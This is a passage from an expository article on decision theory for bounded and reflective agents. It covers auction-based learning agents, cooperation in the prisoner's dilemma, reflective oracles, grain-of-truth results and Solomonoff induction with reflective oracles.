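Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a known sum *x*, which varies from round to round, or a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of pi. The hypothesis "take *x*, and expect *x*" is always right, so the agent can't go on rejecting it. "Take the digit, and expect 0.49" earns about 0.5 on average, as long as the agent can't predict the digits or which tests will turn out well. The agent therefore can't go on rejecting that hypothesis either, or the same one with 0.499 in place of 0.49. So the agent's estimate must rise to at least *x* or 0.5, whichever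 is larger. Since it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much, which it can do only by taking the digit when *x* is below 0.5 and the sum when *x* is above 0.5.

The theory also handles choices that refer to the agent itself. In one such choice, the first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice and would then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the first option almost every time, because the advice "take the first option and expect 0.5" is always accurate, while the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it.

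Oesterheld and colleagues show that such an agent can exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses for each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the amount of money it has. The winner makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that predicts 0.9 but earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins, and soon can't afford to bid. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so a hypothesis that has run out of money can eventually bid again.

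When two of these agents play the prisoner's dilemma, they can learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round and so has no reason to fear retaliation. Suppose both usually cooperate, and one considers the hypothesis that defecting will earn it more than 3. It tests the hypothesis by defecting. If the other agent happens to defect in the same rounds, each test earns only 1, and the first agent can reject the hypothesis. In the earlier example with random exploration, the agents' tests were independent, so defecting looked profitable.

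However, the theory doesn't predict that they will cooperate. Each player can secure a score of 1 by defecting, and almost any pattern of play that gives both more than 1 is a possible outcome. For example, both could defect in 90 percent of rounds and cooperate in the rest, for an average score of 1.2. The guarantees also hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people what odds to accept on a famous conjecture today. And when the hypotheses are all the programs that run within some time limit, the agent needs slightly more time than that limit, so two equally powerful agents can't each have the other among their hypotheses.

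### Predicting agents as powerful as oneself

Game theorists say that a player's beliefs have a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to the strategies the other players actually follow. In a repeated game, players who start with such beliefs and learn by the standard rules of probability end up close to a Nash equilibrium, so none of them could gain much by changing strategy alone. But a player's best strategy depends on their beliefs. If one player adds the other's best strategy to the possibilities they consider, their own best strategy may change, and the other player then has to add the new one.

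A reflective oracle avoids this circularity. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 above *p*?", even for programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*, so it answers yes half the time and the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent.

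*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to build a class of strategies. The class includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are unsure which member of the class they face. The players can therefore hold consistent beliefs about each other. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close it is. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents of this type still need unlimited computing power, so they do not model a bounded gambler.

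Consistent beliefs don't determine how to play the prisoner's dilemma. When the game is played once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Meulemans and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with one in which each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs about how its own choice is correlated with the others'. This allows copies to cooperate. But without further conditions, they prove only that agents converge to a version in which those beliefs may be subjective, so failures like Alice and Bob's remain possible.

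*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) deals only with prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor weighs all computable hypotheses by their simplicity, but it can fail to learn a rule that covers only part of its data. Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. The original predictor may never become certain of the repeated bits. Kusum proves that a version with a reflective oracle does. In a repeated game, the first bit of each pair could be the agent's own move and the second the reply of an opponent who always copies it. The version with the oracle would learn that the opponent copies, even if the agent's own moves followed no computable pattern.

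Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, because it receives each outcome before making the next prediction. A logical inductor has no such guarantee, because it may have to wait a very long time for its answers. However, Kusum's predictor does not choose actions, so an agent that used it against the copying opponent would still need a decision rule for whether to cooperate.
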